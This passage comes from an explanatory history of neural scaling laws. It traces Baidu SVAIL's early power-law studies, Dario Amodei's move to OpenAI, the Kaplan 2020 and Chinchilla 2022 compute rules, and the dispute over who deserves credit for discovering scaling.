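Beyond some size, making a network larger stopped reducing the number of steps. The team also used the same learning rate and batch size for small and large networks, and some of the small ones might have trained faster with different settings. The experiments used at most 10% of each dataset. In the conference talk *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, Hestness (2018) made the milder claim that training time stays roughly constant as models grow.

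Copying the whole network onto every GPU, as SVAIL did for Deep Speech 2, has limits. In the 2018 paper, Ardalani and colleagues therefore argued that hardware designers should give equal priority to model parallelism, which splits a single network among several chips.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, the 2019 paper, used the fitted laws to predict how much data and how large a model would be needed to reach accuracy targets collected from experts and earlier studies. It then estimated the best-case time for one pass through the data on a single chip similar to Nvidia's V100, assuming the chip had unlimited memory.

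| Task | Best result then | Target | Growth in data | Growth in model size | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Image classification | 19.4% of images wrong | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |
| Word modelling | loss of 3.37 | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | about 84 years |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces wrong | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | about 44 years |
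| Character modelling | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | about 9,600 years |

(The speech row doesn't quite add up. With the exponent of −0.291 that the paper lists, going from 9.5% to 4% takes about 20 times the data, not 33.)

These projections extend the lines far beyond the measurements, through the range where the largest runs had started to drift off the trend. The language targets are also close to the estimated floor, where a power law should begin to flatten. Both problems suggest that the recurrent networks in the forecast would have needed even more data. But better designs lower the curve, which reduces the data needed for any target. The forecast is more useful as a guide to the order of magnitude, and to which fields would strain computers most, than as a set of precise requirements.

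Hestness and his colleagues worked through the word model in detail, assuming 23.8 billion parameters and 77 billion words of training data. A more efficient design cut the time for one pass through the data from 84 years to about seven and a half, but a more realistic estimate of memory traffic raised it to almost 13. Spreading each batch over 1,024 chips reduced it to 6.2 days. Each copy of the network still needed about 126 gigabytes of memory, and a chip had only 32, so they split each copy among four chips. The final plan used 2,048 chips and would take 7.2 days per pass, with the chips doing useful arithmetic at only 14.5% of their peak speed.

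Hestness and colleagues concluded that chips for recurrent networks needed much more memory and larger on-chip caches, contrary to the trend in chip design at the time.

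## How the work reached later AI developers, and who gets credit

In 2019 Hestness and his colleagues estimated the requirements of a hypothetical word model with 23.8 billion parameters. Amodei led the project that produced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in 2020. He is the best-documented link between SVAIL and the scaling laws that AI developers now use. Several other former members went to companies that trained very large models, but the records for most of them cover only where they worked, not which ideas they brought with them.

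### From Google Brain to GPT-2

While SVAIL was breaking up, Elon Musk invited Amodei to the dinner in Menlo Park that led to OpenAI's founding. Amodei thought about joining but, Big Technology reports, felt unsure about the new organization and went to Google Brain. He left after ten months and joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on AI safety, having co-written a paper on the subject at Google.

At OpenAI he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in a 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It argued that clever new methods matter little and a few ingredients matter a great deal. He recalled seven:

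- the amount of compute
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale
- two items about normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network stable

The items on data, length of training and normalization echo the speech work. But Amodei meant the document to cover much more than speech or language, including robotics and game-playing systems, so Baidu was at most one of its sources. The document's date is a little uncertain. Amodei dates the hypothesis to 2017 but says that GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, had just come out at the time, and OpenAI released that model in 2018.

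Amodei became more confident later. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a published conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, he traced the change to GPT-2, from 2019. Given five English sentences with French translations and then a sixth English sentence, GPT-2 produced a French one. The translation was terrible, but the model had picked up the pattern from the examples. Amodei concluded that predicting the next word was a rich enough task for larger models to keep improving at it. Even so, he told Patel that in 2019 he put the odds at about 50%.

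He also told Patel that the training data had changed along with the size. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and did not generalize well to other kinds, but generalization started to appear with GPT-2, which was trained on web pages linked on Reddit. The Deep Speech 2 team had suspected that variety mattered in speech data too.

### What OpenAI's 2020 study added

OpenAI published its measurements in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Amodei gave guidance throughout.

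Most of the models were transformers. The team also trained some LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that Baidu had used in 2017. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less accurately.

The team fitted three power laws, each of which applies when the other two quantities are not holding the model back:

loss ∝ parameters^(−0.076)

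loss ∝ tokens^(−0.095)

loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

The loss therefore falls by about 16% with ten times the parameters, 20% with ten times the data and 11% with ten times the compute. The Baidu study had no law for compute. Such a law matters because compute is usually the resource a lab has to ration. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to be trained on less text.

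To find the best division, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss to model size N and the number of training steps S:

loss = (N₀/N)^0.077 + (S₀/S)^0.76

where N₀ and S₀ are fitted constants. The first term is the loss that remains because the model is too small, and the second is the loss that remains because training is unfinished. Doubling the steps removes about 41% of the second term, while doubling the model removes only 5% of the first. After a fairly short run, the second term is small and further training gains little, so extra compute is better spent on a larger model. By their calculation, a lab should stop when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its own limit, this reaches the same loss with 65% less compute.

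Under the resulting rule, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only about 1.8 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this seems to contradict the fitted exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. But the data law describes a large model trained on a limited dataset until it stops improving. The budget rule assumes plenty of text and too little compute, so a larger model helps because it learns more from each token.

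Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu work of 2017 and 2019 "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature", but noted that their results disagreed with Baidu's finding that data had to grow faster than the model. They found that data could grow more slowly, with a model eight times larger needing only about five times the data to avoid overfitting (learning the training examples so closely that performance on new text suffers).

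Their laws could not hold indefinitely either. Like Baidu's formula, they had no term for irreducible error. Extended far enough, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions cross at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though the team thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

### GPT-3, safety and the founding of Anthropic

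OpenAI gave the GPT-3 project 50% to 60% of its compute, according to Big Technology, to scale up about a hundredfold from GPT-2. Amodei was most surprised that the model could write simple Python programs. He told Midha that Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had collected from the web, and that nobody had made a special effort to include it. He inferred that a larger model trained on more code would program much better.

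Jack Clark, Amodei's colleague at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, connected this expectation to Amodei's concern about safety. He told Big Technology that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work". Clark said that anyone who assumes AI will become as smart as a person is bound to worry about whether it is safe.

Amodei gave a fuller version in 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His group measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that the trends would continue up to models costing $10 billion. If they did, AI would have large effects on the economy and on national security. The models were also statistical systems whose behaviour was hard to predict or control, so he thought developers needed to build them with great care.

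Predictable scaling does not remove this second problem, because a scaling law predicts a model's average loss but not what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. For example, Amodei expected the larger GPT-3 to be better, but its ability to write Python still surprised him.

Amodei's work at Google shows that he was interested in safety before these results, so scaling made an existing concern more urgent. That concern was only part of why he left OpenAI. He objected to how the company handled model releases, staffing and its public image, and he did not trust its leaders. Some people at OpenAI thought he was using safety to gain control of the company. Clark and Amodei have an obvious interest in Anthropic's version of events. In December 2020 they left with Amodei's sister Daniela, the researcher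 Chris Olah and several others to found Anthropic. Clark recalled that the founders felt Anthropic's success was inevitable because they had done the scaling-law work.

In 2026 Amodei told Patel that he still held the hypothesis from his OpenAI document. He said the pattern now also appeared in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of training time. He was 90% confident that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Apart from disruptions such as a war over Taiwan, his main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

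Patel objected that no one had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the ones for language models. He also asked whether a system that learned as people do would need so much data and so many specially built training tasks. Amodei agreed that this was puzzling, because models train on trillions of tokens and no person sees trillions of words. He tentatively answered that training a model is partly like human learning and partly like evolution, which gives people a brain that is not a blank slate. Amodei's forecast goes far beyond anything SVAIL measured.

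### DeepMind's revision

Developers followed the 2020 budget rule for about two years. They built models with 175 billion to 530 billion parameters but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The paper came from DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, and Erich Elsen, who had worked on both Deep Speech systems, was a co-author.

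The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They trained each model size for several different lengths of time and noted which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each one to find the minimum. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

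N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. One of these, E, is the irreducible error, which OpenAI's formulas had left out. All three methods suggested that the model and its data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a model roughly three times as large and roughly three times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with OpenAI partly to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a training run. OpenAI had used a schedule of the same length for every model. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end at that point, and this distorted the comparison between short and long training. Many of OpenAI's models were also very small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer,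 Levi and colleagues, 2025) reviews further causes that later researchers found. One is that OpenAI, when counting parameters, left out those that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

The DeepMind team tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and, at a quarter of the size, needed less compute to run. By 2023 Amodei was describing the same equal division to Midha as the basic logic of scaling laws.

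The table shows how much larger a model should be, under each rule, when the training data grows tenfold.

| Study | Question | Growth in model size |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 (word models) | Which model size gives the lowest error on a given amount of data? | about 5 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 (overfitting rule) | How much data does a model need to avoid overfitting? | about 22 times |
| OpenAI, 2020 (budget rule) | How should a lab divide a fixed amount of compute? | about 500 times |
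| DeepMind, 2022 | How should a lab divide a fixed amount of compute? | 10 times |

Only the last two rows are answers to the same question. The figure of 500 is less absurd than it looks, because it assumes about 5,000 times the compute, whereas DeepMind's assumes 100 times. DeepMind's answer is closer to Baidu's, but this does not prove Baidu right and OpenAI wrong, because Baidu's researchers set no compute budget. The first two rows are more comparable, but OpenAI's networks used dropout, a technique that limits overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, and Baidu's word models did not.

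### Where other members went

Rewon Child, who had co-written speech papers at Baidu, helped develop the transformer code for Kaplan and colleagues. Heewoo Jun, an author of the 2017 study, also moved to OpenAI. He co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which extended the laws to images, video and mathematics. He is perhaps the closest personal link between the two research programmes, because he worked on scaling measurements at both companies.

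Sharan Narang went on to work on the language models T5 and PaLM at Google, and then on Llama 2 at Meta. Bryan Catanzaro, Jared Casper and Mostofa Patwary wrote *Megatron-LM* (2019) at Nvidia with three colleagues. Their software splits a single network among many GPUs, as Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos had recommended a year earlier. Diamos helped found MLPerf, a set of standard tests of how fast computers train and run neural networks.

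Hestness joined the chipmaker Cerebras and continued to study scaling. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), on which he is last author, describes a family of models trained according to DeepMind's rule. In *Power Lines* (2025), he and five co-authors worked out scaling laws for batch size and weight decay. Such laws could reduce the need to search for good settings, as his largest runs had required in 2017. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) cites *Power Lines* and two other papers on which Hestness is last author, about predictable training of model families and efficient training of deep transformers.

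### The dispute over priority

The question of who discovered scaling laws drew wider attention in November 2024, after Amodei said on a podcast that he had noticed the effect at Baidu ten years earlier. The South China Morning Post covered the debate in an article that survives in a garbled repost, Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*. That same month, TIME credited Baidu with showing predictable improvement in 2017 and OpenAI with coining the term "scaling laws" in 2020.

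Baidu published first. Deep Speech 2 reported a power law in 2015, and the 2017 study of four fields came out just over two years before OpenAI's. Recent researchers often acknowledge this. Li and colleagues include Deep Speech 2 among the early scaling studies, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that Hestness's team and then Kaplan's laid the foundation of the field. TIME slightly overstates the work when it says that Baidu showed predictable gains from computing power, because the 2017 study did not fit a law for computing power.

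That law and the budget rule built on it are the main argument for crediting OpenAI. OpenAI's measurements also spanned about six orders of magnitude in model size, far more than Baidu's, although the range of data was no wider. Hoffmann and colleagues credit Kaplan's team with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. This is defensible, since Baidu had mainly measured which model size was best for each dataset. OpenAI also acted on its findings by committing most of its compute to GPT-3.

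The name "scaling laws" is a weaker argument for crediting OpenAI, which made the term standard in AI but did not coin it. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 1993 physics paper by Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky called "Scaling laws in learning of classification tasks".

Banko and Brill and several theorists had studied the subject before either Baidu or OpenAI. OpenAI was also not alone in fitting one formula to both data and model size, since Kaplan and colleagues note that another group had recently fitted a similar one. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) describes an old theoretical result in which error scales as model size to the power −1/d, where d is the number of dimensions of the input. Researchers confirmed and extended that result experimentally in a 2020 paper, apparently without knowing of the theory. Two groups can evidently arrive at similar laws independently, so the resemblance between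 Baidu's results and OpenAI's is poor evidence that one led to the other.

The documented influence is fairly modest. OpenAI's team knew the Baidu studies by January 2020 and compared its results with them, but that does not show that the studies prompted the project. In interviews given years later, Amodei, who guided the OpenAI work, traced his own belief in scaling to Baidu, but he does not always tell the story that way. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognize scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020, and did not mention Baidu in that answer. Both accounts can be true if he formed an informal expectation at Baidu and found precise evidence for it at OpenAI.

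Popular accounts tend to base Baidu's claim to credit on Amodei, probably because he is famous. The 2017 study, in which he had no part, is stronger evidence for it.
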